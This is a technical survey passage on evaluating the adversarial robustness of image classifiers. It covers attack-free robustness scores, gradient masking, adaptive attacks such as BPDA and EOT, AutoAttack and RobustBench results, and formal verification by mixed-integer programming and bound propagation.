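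Extreme confidence also masks gradients, because it makes the slope of the cross-entropy loss almost zero. This kind of masking raises the GREAT Score directly. But rounding the input could raise or lower the score, because it does not consistently increase or decrease the confidences. Li and colleagues did not test any network known to mask its gradients.

### Differences between classes

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculated the same average separately for each class, for the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and "dog" in the other four. "Automobile" had the highest in ten. The gap between the best and worst class ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. In the network with the largest gap, automobiles scored 0.652 and cats 0.218.

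Networks with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps, which Shah and colleagues took as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness. But a network that scores about 0.1 overall has little room for a large gap. Their measure of relative inequality, a version of the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes, is lower for the five networks with the highest overall scores (0.10 to 0.15) than for the eight with the lowest (0.19 to 0.33).

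In two of the ImageNet networks, the weakest class scored 0.000, which Shah and colleagues describe as zero certified robustness. Since a misclassified image scores zero, the score mostly means that the network hardly ever classified images from that class correctly.

Li and colleagues used the CW attack to choose the temperature, but Shah and colleagues wanted a method that used no attacks. They chose the temperature at which the networks' ranking by score best matched their ranking by accuracy on unaltered images. For one ImageNet network, this raised the score from 0.545 to 0.800. Choosing the temperature this way can't correct for masking, because a network that masks its gradients can be just as accurate on unaltered images as any other. The class scores also have the same problem with the guarantee, and extreme confidence raises them in the same way. Shah and colleagues didn't test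 any network known to mask its gradients either.

### Clusters in the network's internal features

Another group of scores measures how the network arranges images internally, rather than the distances between the images themselves. A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, from which it computes its answer. If the feature vectors of each class form a tight cluster far from the other clusters, an attacker presumably has to alter an image a lot to change the classifier's answer.

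RDI, the Robustness Difference Index, turns this idea into a number. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, compute it as follows:

1. Run the test images through the network, record their feature vectors, and group them by the class that the network predicts.
2. Average the vectors in each group to get the centre of each class.
3. Find the average distance from the images to their own class centre (IntraD), and the average distance from the class centres to the mean of all the centres (InterD).
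4. Combine the two:

```
RDI  =  (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)
```

The result lies between −1 and 1. If, on average, the centres are 4 units from their common mean and the images are 1 unit from their own centres, RDI is 0.75. The tester needs access to the network's internal features, but not to its gradients or the correct labels.

ROBY, an older score published by Jin and colleagues in 2022, uses similar distances. For each pair of classes, it adds the spreads of the two clusters and subtracts the distance between their centres, so a lower value should mean a more robust network. It also rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 within each network, which Song and colleagues object makes different networks hard to compare.

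Neither score provides a guarantee or measures how much an attacker would have to change an image. Suppose an image's feature vector has to move 5 units to reach another class. If the features move by at most 10 units per unit of change in the image, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.5. If they can move by 100, a change of 0.05 may be enough. RDI could be the same in both cases, because it doesn't measure how far the features move when the image changes.

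Masking can raise RDI. The step classifier gives every image in a class the same output, so if those outputs serve as feature vectors, IntraD is zero and RDI reaches its maximum of 1. A real network whose features are nearly identical within each class and change suddenly between classes would have a high RDI and nearly useless gradients. Song and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones and found that adversarial training raised RDI in almost every case, but they included no network known to mask its gradients.

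RDI took 4.43 seconds on average, about 30 times faster than a PGD attack, which took 133.39 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was also 25 times faster than ROBY. Song and colleagues report that RDI correlates strongly with accuracy under attack but give no coefficient. Their tables cover 31 image classifiers on five datasets and five speech classifiers on a sixth. Within each dataset, RDI ranks the networks in the same order as the attacks do, so the rank correlation is 1 on all six. For ROBY on the CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation works out at about 0.09, when it should be close to −1.

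The agreement is impressive, but the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10 the PGD attack had a budget of 0.1 but took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move each pixel value by at most 0.025 from its starting point. A full-strength attack with that budget would probably fool undefended networks on nearly every image, leaving almost nothing to rank. The order that RDI reproduces may partly reflect how well networks resist an attack that stops too early.

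### The chance that a random change causes an error

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) measures how common adversarial examples are around an image, rather than how close the nearest one is. The measure is the probability that a random change to the image, for example one drawn uniformly from all changes of ℓ∞ size up to ε, alters the network's answer. Computing it requires only the network's output scores.

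These probabilities can be far too small to estimate by simple trial and error, so Webb and colleagues used a method called adaptive multi-level splitting:

1. Draw 10,000 random changes and compute the network's margin over the strongest rival after each one.
2. Keep the tenth of the changes with the smallest margins, and copy them at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy around by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the margin back above the level just reached.
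4. Repeat until the margin reaches zero, and multiply together the fractions kept.

If each round keeps one change in ten, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes nine rounds. Any change the method finds that alters the answer is a real adversarial example. If it finds none, it stops once the estimate drops below a chosen cut-off, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. The tester then has statistical evidence that errors are extremely rare. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes statistical guarantees like this one from guarantees that rest on mathematical proof.

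Webb and colleagues tested their method against formal verification, which is a better benchmark than attacks. They used a collision-detection network with six inputs, small enough to verify formally, and 500 statements about its behaviour, of which 172 were known to be false. Their method found a counterexample to each of the 172 and wrongly rejected none of the others. Plain random sampling missed eight of the false statements, even with ten billion samples. On larger image networks, they could check their estimates only against plain sampling. The two agreed in the cases where errors were common enough for plain sampling to work.

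Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) develop the idea in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, where they call a network probabilistically robust if it resists changes to its inputs with at least a chosen probability when those inputs come from their natural distribution. They first enclose the inputs on which the network might fail in a larger region that is easier to compute, and then sample from that region. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) applies the idea to random forests as well as neural networks.

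A tiny probability of error under random changes doesn't protect against an attacker. For example, suppose a network's margin on a CIFAR-10 image falls linearly, with equal sensitivity to all 3,072 numbers in the image. If changing one number by ε can lower the margin by at most one unit, an attacker who changes every number by ε in its worst direction lowers it by 3,072 units. Uniform random changes of up to ε mostly cancel out, so their total has a standard deviation of only √(3072/3) = 32 units. If the margin is 192 units, or six standard deviations, random changes cause an error about once in a billion tries. But an attacker can remove the same margin by moving every number just 192/3072, or one sixteenth, of ε. With ε = 8/255, that is half of one brightness level, and a single gradient step finds it.

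Real networks often behave in much the same way. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the corresponding formula for Gaussian noise:

```
distance to the nearest error  =  −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value, μ is the error rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the predicted ℓ2 distance to the nearest error is about 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original. The formula is exact for a linear classifier. Ford and colleagues compared its predictions with the distances to the nearest errors that PGD could find on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the two were close for most images.

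The true error rate under random changes depends only on which changes alter the answer, so masking the gradients cannot make it look better. The splitting method can still fail on some masked models because it assumes that the margin varies continuously. If a defence rounds its output scores to a few levels, nearly all the samples may have the same margin, and the method cannot pick out the promising ones. Webb and colleagues also warn that their measure may not suit settings with a real adversary, since the nearest adversarial examples may occupy too small a region for the method to find.

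Ford and colleagues tested defences known to mask their gradients. These included JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and reducing the number of brightness levels, which is another form of the staircase described earlier. None of them improved accuracy on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues concluded that the designers of these defences could have discovered the problem with this simple check.

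Accuracy on noisy images can also be a misleading check on robustness. An adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resisted small malicious changes better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. Adding noise to the training images raised Inception-v3's accuracy on noisy ImageNet pictures from 40.3% to 67.5%, but Ford and colleagues found that such training helps only moderately against attacks. A defence deserves suspicion if it fails to improve accuracy in noise, but even if it succeeds, there may still be adversarial examples very close to the original images.

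### Validation by agreement with attacks

Apart from the statistical measures, the main argument for these scores is that they rank networks in roughly the same order as attacks do. Li and colleagues compared GREAT Score with RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Across the 17 CIFAR-10 networks the rank correlation was 0.66 before calibration and 0.90 after it. The result depended heavily on how they turned logits into confidences:

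| Output layer, with its best temperature | Rank correlation with RobustBench |
| --- | --- |
| Softmax | −0.50 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.71 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax | 0.90 |

They chose the temperature that best matched the distances found by the CW attack, and chose the last of these output layers because it gave the best result. The score therefore agrees with attacks partly because it was fitted to them.

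A more basic problem is that attacks can overestimate robustness. AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, for instance, and a score that agreed perfectly with AutoAttack would have made the same error. Agreement with an attack is good evidence that a score is accurate only for networks on which the attack works.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features usually make attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. This rule is sensible for a ranking, but it removes the cases in which a builder would most want a score that doesn't depend on attacks. A high correlation between such a score and attack results on the remaining networks is weak evidence of how the score would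 behave on a network with masked gradients.

Adding one masked network to the comparison wouldn't necessarily expose the problem either. Suppose a score ranks 17 networks perfectly, and a tester adds a masked network that is the least robust but gets the highest score. The rank correlation with true robustness drops from 1 to 0.68, still slightly higher than GREAT Score's 0.66 before calibration. To find out whether masking inflates a score, a tester has to look at the masked networks separately, as Ford and colleagues did.

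## Attacking the model with full knowledge of it

Networks with masked gradients are hard to use for validating a robustness score because nobody knows how robust they are. An adversarial example still gives a valid upper bound on a network's robustness, regardless of its gradients. Athalye and colleagues therefore assess a defence by trying to break it. They and several later groups hold that a claim of robustness without a proof is only as strong as the best attack the defence has survived.

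That attack has to be adaptive, which means the tester designs it after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how the defence works and no limit except the permitted size of the change to the input. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on computing time. A defence that only makes the search for an adversarial example take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust.

Standard attacks aren't enough because researchers developed and tuned them on existing defences, so they may work badly on a new one, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argue, as an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", that for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For instance, rounding the input stops plain PGD. If they are right, no fixed set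 of attacks is a sufficient test, and an attack adapted to one defence becomes a standard attack when used on the next.

The result then depends on the tester's skill, which is what Weng and colleagues disliked about attacks. But some of that skill is knowing techniques that anyone can learn, including at least one for each kind of obfuscated gradient.

### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

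Many deployed classifiers have the form f(h(x)), where the processing step h leaves ordinary images almost unchanged, so h(x) ≈ x. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(h(x)) is the gradient of f at h(x) multiplied by the derivative of h. If h has no usable derivative, the product is useless, even though the gradient of f may be good.

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get round this. The attacker runs the real h on the forward pass, when computing the classifier's output. On the backward pass, when computing the gradient, the attacker pretends that h is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has slope 1:

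```
∇ f(h(x))   ≈   ∇f, evaluated at the point h(x)
```

Researchers already used the same trick, under the name "straight-through estimator", to train networks.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the defence rounds each to the nearest tenth. The margin of f is 0.46 − u₁u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the rounded pixels. For the image (0.42, 0.77), one BPDA step looks like this:

```
forward pass with the real rounding      h(x) = (0.4, 0.8)
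margin                                   0.46 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.14
slopes of f at (0.4, 0.8)                (−0.8, −0.4)
stand-in slopes for the rounding         (1, 1)
slopes the attacker uses                 (−0.8, −0.4)
move each pixel by 0.05                  x = (0.47, 0.82)
forward pass at the new point            h(x) = (0.5, 0.8), margin 0.06
```

Both slopes are negative, so the attacker increases both pixels to lower the margin. The deployed classifier's true slopes are (0, 0), so ordinary PGD would not have moved the image. Two more steps take the image to (0.57, 0.92), which rounds to (0.6, 0.9). The margin there is −0.08, so the classifier's answer has flipped after a change of 0.15 to each pixel.

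If the attack also ignores the rounding on the forward pass, it targets f alone, and an image that fools f may not fool the deployed model, which rounds its input first. In this example, a search for the smallest change that fools f stops near (0.53, 0.88). The defence rounds that image to (0.5, 0.9), where the margin is 0.01 and the answer is still correct. Athalye and colleagues tested this approach on real defences by replacing the troublesome step on both passes. It failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective than BPDA against another.

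BPDA also works when h is not close to the identity, or when the troublesome step is a layer inside the network. The attacker then needs another differentiable function that approximates that step, and can write one by hand or train a small network to imitate it. Athalye and colleagues wrote one for thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, because entry k is 1 whenever the pixel is above k/10. Their approximation of entry k is x − k/10, clipped to between 0 and 1. (They write that rounding this down recovers the real encoding, but it must be rounded up.) Its slope is 1 for the levels below the pixel's value and 0 for the rest.

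This only crudely approximates a row of jumps, but the attack still worked. The defence designers' own attack had left the network with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget and to 1% at half of it. Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than one with exact gradients.

### Random defences and inner loops

For defences that are random at test time, Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws, and since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, this estimates the slope of the classifier's average output:

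```
∇ E[ f(t(x)) ]  =  E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]  ≈  mean of ∇f(tᵢ(x)) over n random draws tᵢ
```

Suppose the average slope for one pixel is 1, but single draws have a standard deviation of 10. If the draws follow a normal distribution, one draw has the correct sign only 54% of the time, so a PGD step is little better than random. The average of 100 draws has the correct sign 84% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues attacked one defence this way that rescales each ImageNet picture to a random size and pads it with zeros in a random position, giving 12,528 possible combinations. Its designers had tried attacks on small, fixed sets of combinations, and the strongest left the model with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT draws new combinations at every step instead of going through them all, and it reduced the accuracy to 0%. Athalye and colleagues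 counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

Defences with vanishing or exploding gradients need another remedy. One such defence, Defense-GAN, has a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. For each image x, it runs an optimisation loop that searches for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, and then classifies G(z) instead of x.

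Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop with a change of variables, which they call reparameterization. An ideal loop would leave any picture that G can produce unchanged. The attacker can therefore search over z for a picture that is close to x and fools the classifier:

```
minimise   ‖G(z) − x‖²  +  c · loss(G(z))
```

The loss is small when the classifier gives the wrong answer. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. This attack found an adversarial example for every image, and the changes were on average 1.46 times as large as those needed without the defence. However, the real loop finds the closest picture only approximately, and its errors were enough to stop these adversarial examples from working. Athalye and colleagues therefore had to use BPDA against the defence as built, and it succeeded only 45% of the time.

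### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques on the nine defences from ICLR 2018. BPDA was new, while EOT came from earlier work by Athalye and three others. The table gives the accuracy after the attacks. The ℓ2 budgets are scaled by the number of pixels.

| Defence | Images | Budget | Accuracy left | Main technique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% | BPDA |
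| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | ℓ2 0.005 | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random removal of neurons | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% | EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% | EOT |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% | High-confidence examples |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | ℓ2 0.005 | 55% | BPDA |
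| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% | Ordinary gradients |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% | Ordinary gradients |

Of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues count six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. One of the six, PixelDefend, uses a generative model to clean up each image before classifying it, and had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack.

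Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic for detecting adversarial examples from their distances to other images. Its designers said they did not intend it as a defence, but they had reported that even an attack aimed at the detector never succeeded. That attack tried to follow the gradient of the statistic, which is a poor guide because it depends on the image's current nearest neighbours, and these change as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and generated adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

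The last two defences in the table showed no sign of obfuscated gradients, and the attacks did not disprove their designers' claims. The adversarial training proposed by Mądry and colleagues was by far the better of the two, although with 47% accuracy under attack it is still far from solving the problem.

Masking can also undermine adversarial training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The network had trained on examples from its designers' own attack, which the masking weakened, so it did not learn to resist stronger attacks.

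### Thirteen defences with better tests

In 2017 hardly any papers on new defences tested them with adaptive attacks. By 2020 nearly all did, and Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences had become more robust as well. They chose thirteen from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, to cover a variety of ideas. Most of the papers included some kind of adaptive attack, though at least three did not. Tramèr and colleagues found a stronger attack on every one of the thirteen. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, with the same ℓ∞ budget before and after:

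| Defence | Earlier accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

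Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the ensemble diversity defence, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. The defence had no unusual components that might mask gradients. Its designers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced the accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. For the remaining images, they switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced the accuracy to 0%.

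The error-correcting defence's code passed each network's output through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax, then took another logarithm for the loss, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm and using a better loss reduced accuracy under attack to below 20%. Repeating the attack for each wrong class reduced it to below 5%.

The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero, so tiny changes to the image switch neurons on and off and make the loss jump. The gradient at each point is correct but holds only in a tiny region around it. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps and gave a direction the attack could use.

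A tester can also choose a loss that doesn't measure whether the attack succeeds. The generative version of asymmetrical adversarial training has one detector network for each class and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers' attack increased the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising every detector's score equally also does that and leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised each wrong class's score in turn relative to the others, which reduced the accuracy from 55% to 37%.

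ME-Net discards pixels at random and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues attacked its network without this processing and could not get the accuracy below 10%, even though the network had not been trained on adversarial examples. Training on damaged images had apparently made it somewhat robust. Mixup inference, which averages a network's answers over blends of the input with other images, added almost no robustness, raising accuracy under attack only from 42.5% to 43.9%.

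Several of the failed evaluations reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers must design such attacks by hand, and that no automated tool will ever be able to evaluate every defence properly.

### AutoAttack

Many of the mistakes in these evaluations were nevertheless routine ones, such as a bad step size or an unsuitable loss, and software can avoid those. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to choose:

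1. **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The first step is twice the budget ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point it has found.
2. **Targeted APGD-DLR** is the same search with another loss. It aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
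3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class, rather than the highest loss within a fixed budget.
4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The DLR loss (Difference of Logits Ratio) prevents a network from hiding its gradients behind extreme confidence. In its untargeted form it is

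```
DLR  =  − (logit of the correct class − highest other logit)
          / (highest logit − third-highest logit)
```

If the logits are 10, 7 and 4, and the first belongs to the correct class, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change it. Under cross-entropy, the same multiplication would make the computed gradient exactly zero. One network in Croce and Hein's tests had nearly this problem. Its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD-CE and 41.16% under targeted APGD-DLR.

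Different attacks work best on other networks. FAB did not fool a k-winners-take-all network on any image, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it, so it overestimates robustness only when all four fail on an image that could be broken.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The reduction was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken PGD with 180 restarts. A version that averages each gradient over 20 random draws also lowered all nine results for randomised defences, seven of them by more than ten points.

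This consistency is a large part of why AutoAttack became the standard. It needs about as much computation as a typical paper was already using, and two laboratories that run it on the same network get nearly the same number. Croce and Hein presented it as a minimum test for any new defence, not a conclusive one. Tramèr and colleagues note that it had been applied to four of the thirteen defences they studied and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial examples.

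Later work also automated some of the adaptation. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from techniques that had worked in earlier adaptive attacks. On ten of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well. This weakens the claim that adaptation has to be done by hand, although the tool can only use existing techniques.

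### What RobustBench reports now

RobustBench tries to use both kinds of evidence by running AutoAttack on every entry and inviting outside researchers to submit better attacks. It lists the AutoAttack result next to the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure any valid attack has produced.

In April 2026, the leading network for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 had a best known robust accuracy of 73.71% and classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. It is a large network from an ICML 2024 paper and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 defended networks in this category of the list, none more recent than 2024.

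Bunzel names a different network as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. It uses MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training. When an internal feature is close to its average value, MeanSparse outputs the average instead, so small changes to that feature have no effect and the gradient there is zero. When testers combined APGD with BPDA, the accuracy fell to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks this network second.

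The leading network happens to be the one that MeanSparse modified. RobustBench has results before and after the modification for two other networks as well, one of them on its CIFAR-100 list:

| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
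| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, all three networks look one to two points more robust with MeanSparse. BPDA makes them look slightly less robust than they were without MeanSparse. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the method, had also reported results from an adaptive attack. This was a version of PGD that penalises changes to the features the method affects, so that the attack works through the others. On a smaller network, it was stronger than ordinary PGD but still showed a significant gain in robustness.

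Adversarial training has held up much better. In 2020 AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%, and RobustBench still lists 44.04% as the best known result. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but says it scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and doesn't protect against kinds of change left out of training.

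### BPDA as a check

A builder can check a robustness claim by running the same attack twice on the deployed classifier, once with its ordinary gradients and once with BPDA. If robust accuracy falls from 50% to 0%, as it did for thermometer encoding, the 50% was wrong. This holds however crude BPDA's stand-in is, because the stand-in is used only to choose the change to the image. An attack succeeds only if that change is within the budget and the real classifier misclassifies the altered image.

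An attack that uses a bad stand-in can easily miss adversarial examples, though, so an unchanged result proves nothing. ME-Net's designers used BPDA with the identity as the stand-in, and Tramèr and colleagues got the same 35% accuracy when they repeated the attack. Accuracy fell to 15% only when they also averaged the gradient over 40 random draws. They then discovered that the identity was a poor stand-in, because the reconstruction step hardly filled in the missing pixels. Applying BPDA to that step alone didn't help. Since they could not get the network's accuracy below 10% even without its processing, they thought it unlikely that any attack on the full defence would get much below 15%.

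Croce and colleagues doubt that anyone can standardise BPDA, since each defence needs its own differentiable stand-in, and for some there may be no good one. Tramèr and colleagues warn that the technique works only for functions that are already "almost differentiable". One of the thirteen defences they tested rejects an image if random noise changes the network's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the network's answer. The defence's designers attacked it using a loss with four terms, applying BPDA to the two that had no usable gradient, but did not break it. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example with ordinary PGD, then used binary search to find a point between it and the original image that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

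## Proving that no small change can succeed

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of which had already survived an adaptive attack by their own designers. A model that has survived every known attack may still fail against the next one, because attacks try only some of the changes within the budget. A classifier is robust at an image only if none of those changes makes it misclassify the image, and a proof covers all of them.

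Masked gradients can stop an attack, but they can't raise a valid lower bound. Take the staircase classifier again, which rounds its input up to the next tenth and has a margin of 0.65 minus the rounded value. At x = 0.42 its slope is zero, so PGD doesn't move. Someone who wants a proof for changes of up to 0.18 ignores the slope and follows the whole range of inputs through the classifier:

```
inputs within 0.18 of 0.42      0.24 to 0.60
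after rounding up               0.3  to 0.6
margin                          0.05 to 0.35
```

The margin is positive throughout, so no change of 0.18 or less alters the answer. With a budget of 0.19, the range ends at 0.61, which rounds up to 0.7. The lowest margin is then −0.05, so the proof correctly fails. The proof also has to include the rounding, because the network without it is safe for any change below 0.23, but the deployed classifier is not.

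### Exact verification and its cost

Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. If we fix which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine whether any permitted image gives a rival class the higher score. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, so an exact verifier has to rule out large groups of patterns together.

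One way to prove robustness is to use a satisfiability solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of constraints or shows that none exist. The constraints describe the network, the budget and the condition that a rival class wins. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if there is no solution, the image is robust at that budget. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a solver called Reluplex, repeating the search with larger and smaller budgets until the minimum distortion was known to within 0.001. The problem is NP-complete, and the paper notes that verifiers at the time could handle only a few hundred neurons.

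Another way is mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear function when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each ReLU a switch a that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y has to satisfy

```
y ≥ 0        y ≥ z        y ≤ u·a        y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
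```

When a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

A ReLU needs a switch only if its input can be both positive and negative within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues call such a ReLU unstable. If they could show that an input always stayed on one side of zero, they replaced the ReLU with a linear function. The number of unstable ReLUs affected the running time far more than the total number did, as these MNIST networks show for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1:

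| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable, on average | Mean time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small CNN, trained to be provable | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same design, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Larger CNN, trained to be provable | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained to be provable by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The largest network they verified had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images, but the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images, so only the other 27% were candidates for a proof of robustness.

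### Bound propagation on a two-neuron network

Tjeng and colleagues call their verifier complete because, given enough time, it finds either a proof or an adversarial example for every image. Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes inconclusive. Most of them use bound propagation, which computes a range of possible values for each layer of the network in turn.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

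```
h1      =  max(0, x1 − x2)
h2      =  max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.9)
margin  =  h1 − h2 + 0.2
```

For the image (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 0.2, h2 is 0.1 and the margin is 0.3. Interval arithmetic gives the following ranges for two ℓ∞ budgets:

```
                     budget 0.05         budget 0.12
x1                   0.55 to 0.65        0.48 to 0.72
x2                   0.35 to 0.45        0.28 to 0.52
x1 − x2              0.10 to 0.30       −0.04 to 0.44
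x1 + x2 − 0.9        0.00 to 0.20       −0.14 to 0.34
h1                   0.10 to 0.30        0.00 to 0.44
h2                   0.00 to 0.20        0.00 to 0.34
lowest margin        0.10               −0.14
```

The method proves that the image is safe at the smaller budget. It gives no answer at the larger one, 0.12, although the image is robust there because the true minimum distortion is 0.15. The figure of −0.14 combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, but h1 is lowest when x1 is small and h2 is highest when x1 is large, so no image produces both values. Interval arithmetic does not account for such dependencies, and the resulting error accumulates from layer to layer. In this example it can prove safety only for budgets below 0.075, half the true minimum.

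Linear bound propagation keeps some of the connections between neurons by bounding each one with straight lines in terms of the network's inputs, instead of a fixed range. For h2 at the larger budget, the upper line runs from 0 at the ReLU's lowest possible input (−0.14) to 0.34 at its highest (0.34), and the ReLU never rises above it. Tjeng and colleagues' inequalities give the same upper limit if the switch can take any value between 0 and 1. For h1, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. A slope of 1 gives a lowest margin of −0.01, just short of a proof, but a slope of 0.708 gives about +0.002, which proves that no change within the budget can succeed.

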